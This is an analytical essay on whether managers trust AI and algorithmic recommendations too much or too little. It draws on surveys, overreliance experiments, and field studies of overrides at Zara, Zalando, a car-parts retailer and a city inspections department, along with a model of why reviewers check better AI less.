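The survey's main gap is between people who manage others and people who don't, although headlines focused on executives. The 18.5-point difference between managers and individual contributors is too large to be chance, but the 2-point difference between managers and executives is small enough to be (its standard error is about 2.4 points, if we treat the survey as a simple random sample). On this measure, there is no sign that reaching the top of a company makes a manager trust AI more. About two-thirds of managers and executives did not say that they trusted AI over themselves.

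According to International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026), senior leaders were 2.5 times as likely as workers to trust AI outputs, and more than twice as likely to favour AI over advice from a knowledgeable colleague. Among senior leaders, 85 percent were at least somewhat optimistic about what AI would do for their organisation, compared with 56 percent of employees. In the surveys of business students in south China, managers also gave AI more weight than other employees did.

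*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) compares AI with people's own judgement on "work decisions", which leaves open which decisions they had in mind. An executive may have been thinking of a market summary, and an individual contributor of a customer's contract. A person can also prefer AI to her own judgement either because she thinks highly of AI or because she thinks poorly of her own judgement on that subject. A finance chief who knows little about advertising might sensibly trust AI more than herself on it, but still trust the head of marketing more than AI.

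How much executives appear to trust AI can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Batchelder mentions 2025 research by the software company SAP in which 74 percent of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice. That figure compares AI with other people, whereas Charter's 33 percent compares it with oneself, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that executives' trust has fallen since then. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another adviser's, so we should expect the SAP figure to be higher.

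*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 US workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. Of those surveyed, 97 percent said they turn to their own judgement, coworkers or managers before AI. This doesn't contradict Charter's results, since a manager can start with her own view and still defer to the AI when its advice differs.

### Why managers might trust AI more than employees do

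Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks part of the gap comes from differences between managers' and employees' work. AI is good at summaries and general answers, which leaders often need, whereas employees more often need a specific answer to an immediate problem. If he is right, both groups may be well calibrated, with managers trusting AI more because it is better at the tasks they give it.

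Another possible explanation is that managers see fewer of the AI's mistakes. An employee who puts a wrong figure from an AI into an invoice will probably hear about it from the customer. An executive who reads an AI summary of an 80-page report may never find out what it left out. Elliott told Peck about technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and expect their teams to turn it quickly into a product, not realizing how much harder that is. The teams, rather than the executives, then run into the problems. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them err, so someone who rarely sees the errors has less reason to lose confidence.

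Yet Batchelder reports that 81 percent of executives say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71 percent of workers. If these answers are accurate, executives should find more mistakes than workers, not fewer. But people may overstate how often they check, and some mistakes are easy to miss, such as when every figure in a summary is correct but the most important risk is left out.

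Managers may also use AI more often. Everyone in Charter's sample uses it at work, so non-users can't explain the gap, but daily and occasional users could still differ. Even if heavier use goes with more trust, it is unclear whether use increases trust or trust increases use.

Elliott mainly attributes leaders' trust in AI to pressure to respond quickly and look as if they have all the answers. This is plausible, but the pressure can't be specific to executives, since managers lower down trusted AI just as much. It would have to begin when someone first becomes responsible for other people's work.

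Rivalry might explain why some leaders prefer advice from AI to advice from a colleague. Board Agenda's *Why insecure leaders trust algorithms over advisers* (2019) describes three experiments by the psychologist Ingvild Müller Seljeseth, in which more than 500 business students answered questions as leaders would. She concluded that insecure leaders are more willing to take advice from an algorithm because they don't see it as competing with them. When students estimated the number of peas in a jar, those in secure positions were more likely to take the advice of earlier participants. However, rivalry can't explain why a manager would trust AI over her own judgment, and the students had no real jobs at stake.

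The most worrying result in Charter's survey may be that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI outputs that they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid that a mistake will cost them their job. An executive who uses an output she doubts is relying on AI without trusting it, so lowering her trust further might not change what she does. This isn't necessarily overreliance, because she may use the output as a rough draft, or it may turn out to be right. Peck points out that the survey did not record whether executives follow AI's advice when they make important decisions.

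### How to tell overreliance from justified trust

A manager who trusts an AI's judgement over her own may be correct that it is better. If she is right about 70 percent of investment cases and the AI is right about 80 percent, she would do better to follow the AI every time than to rely on herself. But she would then follow it in the 20 percent of cases where it is wrong, which is overreliance by the usual definition.

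An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the problem. The AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials, and participants could follow or override it. They overrode 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the incorrect advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to override. Two of the conditions, which presented the advice differently, compare with a person who always follows the AI as follows:

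| | Follows correct advice | Overrides wrong advice | Appropriate reliance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Fourth condition | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The last column is the average of the first two, weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong. For the fourth condition, it is 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9. People in the fourth condition followed more wrong advice than those in the first, but they responded appropriately more often overall. The hypothetical person who never overrides the AI gets the best score despite accepting all of its mistakes.

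We therefore can't conclude from how often executives follow wrong advice that they should follow less advice. That also depends on how much correct advice they would reject if they became more sceptical, and on how much harm each kind of error does. Approving one disastrous acquisition could outweigh the benefit of a dozen sound decisions. Ideally, managers would get better at telling good advice from bad, which would let them beat 75 percent.

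A good test therefore needs questions with known answers, some cases where the AI is wrong, and a record of what people would have decided without it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran such an experiment. Participants solved reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 93 percent of the chatbot's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who generally trusted technology more were more likely to follow the faulty advice, while people who enjoy thinking hard rejected it more often.

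One objection to such experiments is that people who are used to reliable chatbots have good reason to believe the one in the experiment. Another experiment from 2026 used an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions, so that deferring to it could not count as sensible delegation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27 percent without AI and 9 percent with it. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy with AI to only 16 percent. This shows that following the model was harmful, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because following it could still have been reasonable if people had no way of knowing how bad it was.

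Testing whether people follow AI in particular too readily also requires a human adviser who makes the same mistakes. The University of Bayreuth (2026) included one in a paid experiment in which people chose between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper overall. An AI chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human financial adviser gave either the correct recommendation or a biased one. The AI helped people when its advice was correct and strongly misled them when it was biased. However, participants were choosing as consumers, so this experiment and the reasoning experiments provide little evidence about executives.

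Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered an experiment that applies several of these ideas to people with at least a year of formal leadership responsibility. It has three cases:

1. Participants value a 20,000-square-metre warehouse. The seller suggests $5.2 million, but comparable buildings sold for an average of $222 per square metre, which implies $4.44 million.
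2. They estimate the chance that a job candidate who passed a test is "elite". Only 10 in 1,000 candidates are, and the test passes 95 percent of those and 5 percent of everyone else. So 9.5 of the 59 people who pass are elite, or about 16 percent.
3. They decide whether to finish an AI project that has already cost $90 million. A full launch would cost another $10 million and would probably lose money. A version for internal use would cost $2 million and save $1–2 million over three years.

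In the first two cases, half the leaders get correct AI advice after giving their own answer, and the other half get none. In the third case, everyone answers first, and then the AI wrongly advises them to launch the product to protect the money already spent. That money is gone whatever they choose, and the case includes enough facts to see that the advice is wrong. If the leaders who had received good advice move further toward the bad advice than the others, that would suggest that an AI's good record makes leaders less critical of its mistakes. Rønning also recorded the leaders' initial trust in AI, so he can examine whether it matters.

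Rønning finished collecting data in September 2026, but the registry entry, last updated on 6 November, lists no results. He had wanted at least 200 leaders and got 102, with 53 in the group that received AI advice throughout and 49 in the other group. With groups this small, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.55 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a moderate effect. The experiment has no human adviser. Only about 20 of the people who completed it were not eligible leaders, which is far too few to tell whether leaders follow bad AI advice more readily than the people who work for them.

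## Why do managers overrule recommendations, and does it pay?

Managers who use software that recommends prices, stock levels or staffing often overrule it, even when it has a good record. This pays mainly when they have relevant information that the software lacks. At one car-parts retailer, buyers' overrides lowered profit overall but raised it on new products, whose short sales histories gave the software little data.

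The evidence comes from companies and public agencies rather than laboratories. Most of the systems are forecasting and optimisation algorithms that work quite differently from today's language models. The researchers mainly recorded people's decisions and the results, rather than how much people trusted the software. Managers may therefore have overruled it out of distrust, or because of habit, workload, self-interest or private knowledge.

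### Zara: clearing stock or earning revenue

The Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale at the end of each season that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. In each country one manager, helped by a small committee, decides every week how far to cut prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied what these managers did after Zara gave them software that recommended markdowns. The software forecast demand, then searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale.

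In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised Zara's clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow its price recommendations voluntarily, but many didn't. In the winter 2010 sale, managers set the recommended price 61.0 percent of the time in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent of the time in the 22 countries where franchisees owned them.

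When managers departed from the recommended price, they usually charged less. Franchise managers went below it in 38.5 percent of cases and above it in 15.1 percent. Often the software recommended keeping a price unchanged and the manager cut it anyway.

These cuts fit the rule managers had used before the software arrived. Their weekly report showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If the stock would outlast the clearance period, they cut the price. They also cut prices to merge two price categories, because company rules didn't allow merged categories to split again and the manager then had one fewer price to set each week.

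Clearing the stock and maximising revenue can require different prices. In an invented example, a country's stores have 100 jackets left, which will be worthless after the sale. They would sell 60 at €40, for €2,400, or all 100 at €20, for €2,000. The software would recommend €40, but the old rule favours €20 because 40 unsold jackets look like a failure.

Managers overruled the software more often on slow-selling products, as they would if they were still following the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 0.9-percentage-point higher chance of an override. That is small compared with the average override rate of 39 percent, but slow sellers can have many weeks of stock left. Managers who overruled the software also tended to end up with fewer price categories than it had recommended, which is consistent with the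 old rule.

Workload had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. For each additional price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 points more likely to overrule the software, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to, though the franchise result is statistically weaker. A busy manager can save effort by accepting the recommendations, or by cutting prices until categories merge, which leaves her less to do next week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest an explanation for each group, though the data can't confirm either. Managers of Zara's own stores all set prices at headquarters in Spain and may have felt they had to prove themselves to one another. Franchise managers worked apart and may have seen the software as a tool for complicated cases.

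Zara then changed the software's display twice. In summer 2011 it began to show managers the measure the software was maximising, clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. In summer 2012 Zara added each manager's own figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. Franchise adherence, which had a baseline of 46.4 percent, then rose by about 9.5 points relative to the change in Zara's own stores. The likely reason is that a manager can't tell whether a score of 42 is good until she learns that she had 47 at the same point last year.

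This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because all the managers got the new displays at the same time and the comparison group had helped to design them. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the 25% of franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among the 25% who had followed it most. Some of that narrowing would probably have happened anyway, since unusually low and high figures tend to move back toward the average, but this wouldn't explain why the overall average rose.

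Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe lack of trust as a major obstacle to such software, but they had data on prices, not on trust. A Zara manager could have fully believed the revenue forecast and still cut the price because she wanted to empty the shelves. The 2012 change made revenue easier to judge without giving managers new evidence about the software's accuracy, and many of them then followed the software more. This suggests that at least some overrides came from managers pursuing a different goal.

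The study also provides more evidence about why managers overrule software than about what their overrides cost. Revenue and adherence were both higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but other things changed in those three years. The pilot is still the best evidence that the overrides lost money.

### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

A pilot in the inspections department of a large US city gives a clearer measure of whether the software was right. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, examined how restaurant inspectors responded to lists that algorithms had helped to compile. The inspectors did not manage other people, but they decided where to spend their own time. They were supposed to visit every establishment in their area twice a year but reached only about 40 percent, so it mattered that they chose the worst ones.

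An earlier draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, sets out the details. In February and March 2016, each inspector ranked the restaurants in his or her area in the order he or she intended to visit them. The city then added restaurants from two other rankings:

- A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations.
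- A more elaborate one, a machine-learning model called a random forest, also used reviews and other information from Yelp.

The city's data team shuffled the restaurants from all three rankings together and asked the inspectors to work down the resulting list.

The department gave each violation 1, 2 or 5 points depending on its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. The algorithms' picks averaged about 5 points more, equivalent to one extra violation of the most serious kind, such as inadequate refrigeration. Kim and colleagues put the improvement at over 50 percent. The simple average of past violations did about as well as the elaborate model, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

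Inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in their top 20, but only 27 to 29 percent of those that a single algorithm had ranked there. They had to skip many restaurants, because the lists had 1,042 entries and they managed 361 visits. But if they had chosen at random, they would have visited about 42 percent of the top-ranked restaurants from each ranking.

Afterwards, inspectors most often cited distance, saying that the lists ignored travel time and that they had tried to visit nearby restaurants. But they often drove to a restaurant when one of the algorithms' picks that they had not yet visited was closer. Their choices also did not clearly favour restaurants with more serious violations, more customers or more overdue inspections. Restaurants on the inspectors' own lists had gone 181 days since their last visit, compared with 153 to 165 days for the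 algorithms' picks, a difference that could easily be chance. The published paper concludes that inspectors partly had other goals in mind, but that their overrides did not improve results on those goals overall.

The inspectors may have been using rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with seafood restaurants, chains, and older or cheaper restaurants. The restaurants inspectors prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' picks. The differences on the other features were small, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

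Aversion to algorithms can't easily explain the overrides, because nobody told the inspectors that an algorithm had chosen the extra restaurants. They knew only that the data team had used data to find places likely to have violations, and the department said the inspectors were enthusiastic about the idea. They may have trusted their own judgement more, and the study's design may have encouraged this by asking them to write down their own choices first. Glaeser and colleagues point out that inspectors rarely planned ahead and so were unlikely to be attached to a particular order, but they could still have been attached to particular restaurants.

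The main uncertainty concerns the restaurants nobody visited. If inspectors skipped algorithm picks they knew to be clean, the picks they did visit would make the algorithms look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors didn't visit only the algorithms' highest-ranked picks, but inspectors could still have chosen based on things only they knew. For example, one official said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more inspections as the season approaches.

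### Car parts: costly overrides, except on new products

A US retailer of replacement car parts used software that forecast demand in each store from local car registrations, weather and sales histories, and recommended slow-selling products for removal. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer ignored some of these overrides to find out what they cost and whether the buyers were acting on pride or useful knowledge.

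Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The company they studied carried out the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

The average combines very different results across products. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent on products still new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

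Buyers had information about new parts that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, dealers usually handle its repairs and order the parts from manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore learn which parts are selling well before an independent retailer has much sales history of its own. In interviews, buyers said they talked to these manufacturers regularly. Such conversations add little for a ten-year-old part, because the retailer already has years of sales records.

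A buyer who distrusted the software equally for every product would be about right on new products but badly wrong on old ones. Her trust would have what Lee and See call low resolution. The retailer could do better by accepting overrides only on new products than by accepting or ignoring all of them. If new products brought in 5 percent of profit (an invented share), the 23 percent gain from overrides on them would raise total profit by about 1.2 percent, whereas letting buyers overrule the software on everything lowered it by 5.77 percent.

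Another option is to let people correct the software's inputs. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) ran an experiment at a spare-parts chain whose merchants could change the sales forecast before an algorithm decided how much to stock. Letting merchants make these changes raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the software.

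The merchants' adjustments were valuable because they were usually in the right direction and roughly the right size. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the correction needed. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and actual sales are 90. Cutting the forecast by 10 makes it exactly right, cutting it by 20 leaves it off by 10 again, and cutting it by more than 20 makes it worse than the original.

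Kesavan and colleagues, in the paper's *Web Appendix*, extend this reasoning to many forecasts at once. Let *e* be the software's error (forecast minus actual sales) and *a* the merchant's adjustment:

variance of the new error = var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*)

The term var(*a*) is the noise that adjustments add. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments reduce the variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(*a*), so merchants can have real private knowledge and still make forecasts worse.

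At this chain, var(*a*) was 2,361.2 and the covariance was −2,064.8, so the variance changed by 2,361.2 − 2 × 2,064.8 = −1,768.4. Dividing the size of the covariance by var(*a*) gives 0.87, which means that when merchants changed a forecast by 10 units, it needed a correction of about 8.7 units in that direction on average. If it had needed only 5 units, the merchants' changes would have left the variance the same.

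Merchants' adjustments again helped new products most, reducing the average squared error by about 61 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for established products. Among established products, only those that had earned the most the year before became more profitable. Yet merchants adjusted low-earning established products almost as often as high-earning ones (79 versus 82 percent).

The two car-parts experiments had opposite results on average, possibly because people intervened at different stages. A merchant who expects a new part to sell well can raise its forecast and still let the algorithm calculate which stores should stock it. A buyer who rejects a recommended removal also replaces that calculation with her own. However, neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly, and the software's task also differed, so timing may not fully explain the results.

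### Zalando: blocking the overrides that look worst

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm chooses a discount between 0 and 70 percent each week for every product in every country, aiming to maximize profit at a given revenue target. The resulting price takes effect unless a category manager, who follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, replaces the discount with a deeper one. In the period that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, these overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

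Category managers notice changes in fashion that are hard to put into a database. But they always propose the same discount in every country, which keeps their task manageable but ignores differences in demand. If a coat sells badly in Spain and well in Finland, the algorithm can cut the price in Spain alone, while a category manager who cuts it in Spain also cuts it in Finland and loses margin there.

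Zalando can predict how good an override is before any customer sees the price, by using its own forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. Huelden and colleagues tested these predictions in two experiments that randomly blocked overrides on some products and allowed them on others.

To limit the risk, Huelden and colleagues first blocked only the half of overrides that looked worst. The experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The category managers did not know about it, so they had no reason to change their behaviour. Blocking their overrides raised prices by about 30 percent and cut revenue by 60 percent, but raised profit by 237 percent. The profit increase is so large partly because these products earned little when the overrides went through. When the researchers split these products into two halves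 by predicted quality, one half was making a loss.

They then ran a 13-day experiment with about 650,000 products in eight countries, blocking every override in the treatment group regardless of its predicted quality. On the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38 percent. Profit fell by an estimated 13 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 29 percent to a rise of about 4 percent. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether abolishing overrides would lower profit or leave it about the same, though a large gain is unlikely.

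The effect of blocking overrides also depended on their predicted quality. Blocking the better half cut profit on those products by 32 percent. Blocking the worse half raised profit by an estimated 10.5 percent, but that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Suppose each half of the products earns €100 in profit when Zalando accepts all the overrides. The estimates then imply the following:

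| Policy | Profit on products with the worse overrides | Profit on products with the better overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every override | €100 | €100 | €200 |
| Block every override | €110.50 | €67.90 | €178.40 |
| Block only the worse half | €110.50 | €100 | €210.50 |

Selective blocking performs best, but its advantage over accepting everything depends entirely on the uncertain 10.5 percent estimate. The worse half of the overrides in this experiment corresponds to those Zalando blocked in the smaller one, where the gain was 237 percent. In the larger experiment, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 30 percent. The countries and products differed, and percentages of a small profit are unstable, but a company considering such a filter should expect a gain much nearer the larger experiment's estimate. Both experiments were also short, and two weeks of profit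 may make blocking look better than it is if higher prices leave more stock to clear later in the season.

The results suggest that distrust alone doesn't explain why managers overrule good software. In interviews, category managers did say they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it reached its prices. But the better half of their overrides earned money, so acting on that distrust wasn't always a mistake. Huelden and colleagues did not measure how many overrides distrust caused.

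A profitable override doesn't prove that the manager knew something the algorithm didn't. Zalando limits how far the algorithm can move a price from one week to the next, in case the forecast is wrong, but category managers can exceed that limit. Huelden and colleagues believe that in many good overrides, the forecast already favoured a deeper discount than the limit allowed. In these cases, the manager contributes the confidence to exceed the limit, so Zalando might get part of the same benefit by loosening it when the manager and the forecast agree.

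### Knowledge, habit and self-interest

People who can overrule an algorithm differ widely in how well they do it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who had this power. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. If managers vary as much, a company that looks only at the average result of overrides could end up stopping the few managers who improve on the algorithm.

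Managers can also have valuable knowledge that no one has tried to record. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where team leaders had always assigned cases to legal analysts. In the second half of 2023, an algorithm assigned the cases for a random group of analysts instead, using the complexity of each case, the legal deadlines and the expected working time. The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

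Analysts finished about 40 percent of cases on time when team leaders assigned the work, and about 5 percentage points fewer when the algorithm did. Fines and appeals gave no evidence that the quality of decisions had changed. Team leaders had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match them this way. The agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts, so it could hardly take their strengths into account.

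Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that a system that recommends assignments but lets managers overrule them might do better. Their experiment removed managers' judgement entirely and also evened out workloads, so it can't isolate the value of overrides. In another part of the experiment, the agency showed analysts suggested completion dates for some cases to help them plan their work. This raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly in cases that team leaders had assigned.

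An override can also serve the manager rather than the company. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers were bypassing software that recommends where to place workers. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), IT之家's Chinese account of the story, some managers had asked engineers to switch off automatic functions. Some wanted to keep more workers in their own area to protect its productivity, while others believed they needed more people than the software allowed. Amazon called the story's central premise incorrect. It said it was testing the system in only a few US warehouses and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

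BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the resistance to distrust of the recommendations, particularly when they seemed to threaten an area's output. But a manager could believe that the software was right for the warehouse as a whole and still refuse to give up her workers, because her own results would suffer. Her override would look the same in the log as one by a manager who knew that a late delivery was about to arrive. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could harm them when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had badly aligned incentives.

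An override is more likely to be based on knowledge when the manager can name a relevant fact that is missing from the software's data, such as a supplier's report about a new part or an analyst's experience with complex cases. Overrides made out of habit tend to follow a pattern that doesn't depend on such facts. Zara's managers kept cutting prices when stock was high, and Zalando's gave the same discount in every country. But a pattern doesn't prove habit, since a manager who always lowers the software's forecasts may be correcting forecasts that are always too high.

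Comparing results is a better test, but ordinary records don't show what would have happened without the override. According to one of the Amazon documents, the company couldn't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. The car-parts retailer and Zalando solved this problem less drastically by letting managers propose overrides, ignoring a random share of them for a limited time, and comparing the profits.

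## Does a better AI make the person checking it less careful?

A manager can overrule a bad recommendation only if she notices the problem, which usually requires examining the recommendation. The better the AI, the less often she will find a mistake, so a busy manager has good reason to check less. In the best-known experiment, recruiters spent less time on each résumé with a good AI than with a mediocre one. But the two groups' decisions were about equally accurate, and the recruiters with the good AI would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

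### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains the problem with a simple model. A reviewer must decide whether to hire an applicant who is either suitable or unsuitable. An AI gives the applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the AI's precision *a* determines how informative the score is. Suitable applicants' scores have the density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹, and unsuitable applicants' scores have the mirror image, *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the score is useless. As *a* rises, suitable applicants' scores bunch up near 1 and unsuitable applicants' scores near 0.

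The reviewer then decides whether to check:

1. She works out how likely the applicant is to be suitable. If half of all applicants are, the odds are (*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹ to 1.
2. She can go by the score and choose the likelier answer, or pay a cost *C* to find out the truth for certain. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, so checking is worth 1 − *C*.
3. She therefore checks only if the probability that the applicant is suitable lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

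Suppose *C* is 0.2, so she checks whenever she is less than 80 percent sure. If the AI's precision is 2.5, a score of 0.9 means odds of 27 to 1, and she hires the applicant without checking. A score of 0.6 means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 65 percent, so she checks.

| Precision *a* | AI alone is right | Cases she checks | Errors among unchecked cases | Joint accuracy | Her payoff, net of checking costs |
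|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 7% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1.3% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

When precision rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the AI makes half as many errors per unchecked case, but the reviewer leaves six times as many cases unchecked, so joint accuracy falls. At a precision of 5, the reviewer has almost stopped checking, but the AI makes so few errors that this hardly matters.

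The reviewer's payoff rises throughout, so checking less is reasonable for her. Her employer also gains if it weighs errors against effort as she does. Moving from 1.5 to 2.5 adds about 2.9 errors per 100 cases and saves about 51 checks. If the employer pays for the checks, the change leaves it worse off only if an error hurts it more than about 3.5 times as much as it hurts her. That seems plausible in hiring, where a bad choice can cost a company months of salary and the recruiter very little.

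In the model, distrust can also make decisions more accurate. A reviewer who underestimates the AI's precision checks more often, and she always finds the truth when she checks. Dell'Acqua points out that this result depends on the assumption of perfect checks, which rules out cases where an overconfident reviewer overrules a more accurate AI.

The result changes quite a lot if a check still costs 0.2 but gives the right answer only 90 percent of the time. The reviewer then checks only when she is less than 70 percent sure. Joint accuracy is 90 percent with a useless AI, 86.7 percent at an AI precision of 1.5, 89.6 percent at 2.5 and 97.9 percent at 5. A better AI still makes decisions worse at first, but accuracy is lowest when the AI is still much worse than the reviewer.

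Most later theoretical work also finds a tension between better AI and careful checking. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Bastani and Cachon (2025) studied contracts for human oversight and showed that more reliable AI can make vigilance harder to reward. The cost of finding a mistake shows why. If a check takes €20 of someone's time, finding one error through random checks costs €100 on average when the AI is wrong in one case in five, and €2,000 when it is wrong in one case in a hundred. The same summary describes a model by Lu and Tomlin (2025) in which managers may put less effort into their own forecasts once they have a prediction machine.

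*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how well a person can verify the AI's work. In its model, people who verify well produce better work with AI, while others rationally delegate too much and produce worse work than they would have without it.

### What happened when recruiters got a better AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience. He paid them their usual hourly rate, which averaged $40.25, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each had an hour to go through 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview.

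The applications came from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good every applicant was at maths. He told the recruiters to judge only maths ability. He randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The "bad" AI was right about 75 percent of the time and the "good" one about 85 percent. The "perfect" one always gave the true answer, but he told recruiters only that it was right more than 99 percent of the time.

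The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results below cover the remaining 32 applications, on which the recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each figure for an AI group is the average of the group without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effect for that AI group.

| | No AI | "Bad" AI | "Good" AI | "Perfect" AI |
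|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The paper is best known for the claim that recruiters did better with the bad AI than with the good one, but its evidence for this is weak. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52), although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". The evidence is a little stronger on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision. The bad-AI group scored about 7.4 and the good-AI group 7.2, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

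The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good AI. But recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI, and clicked on about as many sections of each application. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a mediocre AI slows people down than that a good one makes them careless. A recruiter who knows that her AI is wrong a quarter of the time may need the extra seconds to decide whether to believe it.

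The recruiters' accuracy is also evidence against the idea that they delegated too much. Recruiters with the good AI were right 74 percent of the time, but would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Those with the perfect AI overruled it in about 15 percent of cases and were wrong every time. On these figures, the recruiters with the two better AIs relied on them too little overall, even if they also missed some mistakes.

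The recruiters agreed with the bad AI in only 53 percent of cases, which is puzzlingly low. If they had ignored it, they would have agreed with it in 62.5 percent of cases, assuming that the recruiters and the AI were each right 75 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated. The 53 percent figure comes from a regression with several controls, so the finding that agreement rose with the AI's quality is more reliable than the exact percentage.

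According to Dell'Acqua, the bad AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. It raised accuracy by 3.1 points among those who said they had considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the others. The experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points, against 16.8 for the others), apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves. This makes sense, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

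We can't tell how much trust affected these results. Recruiters were asked in a final questionnaire whether they had trusted the AI's recommendations, but none of the paper's result tables uses their answers. Recruiters may have slowed down because they distrusted the bad AI, or because they had read that it was wrong in a quarter of cases and reacted as the model predicts.

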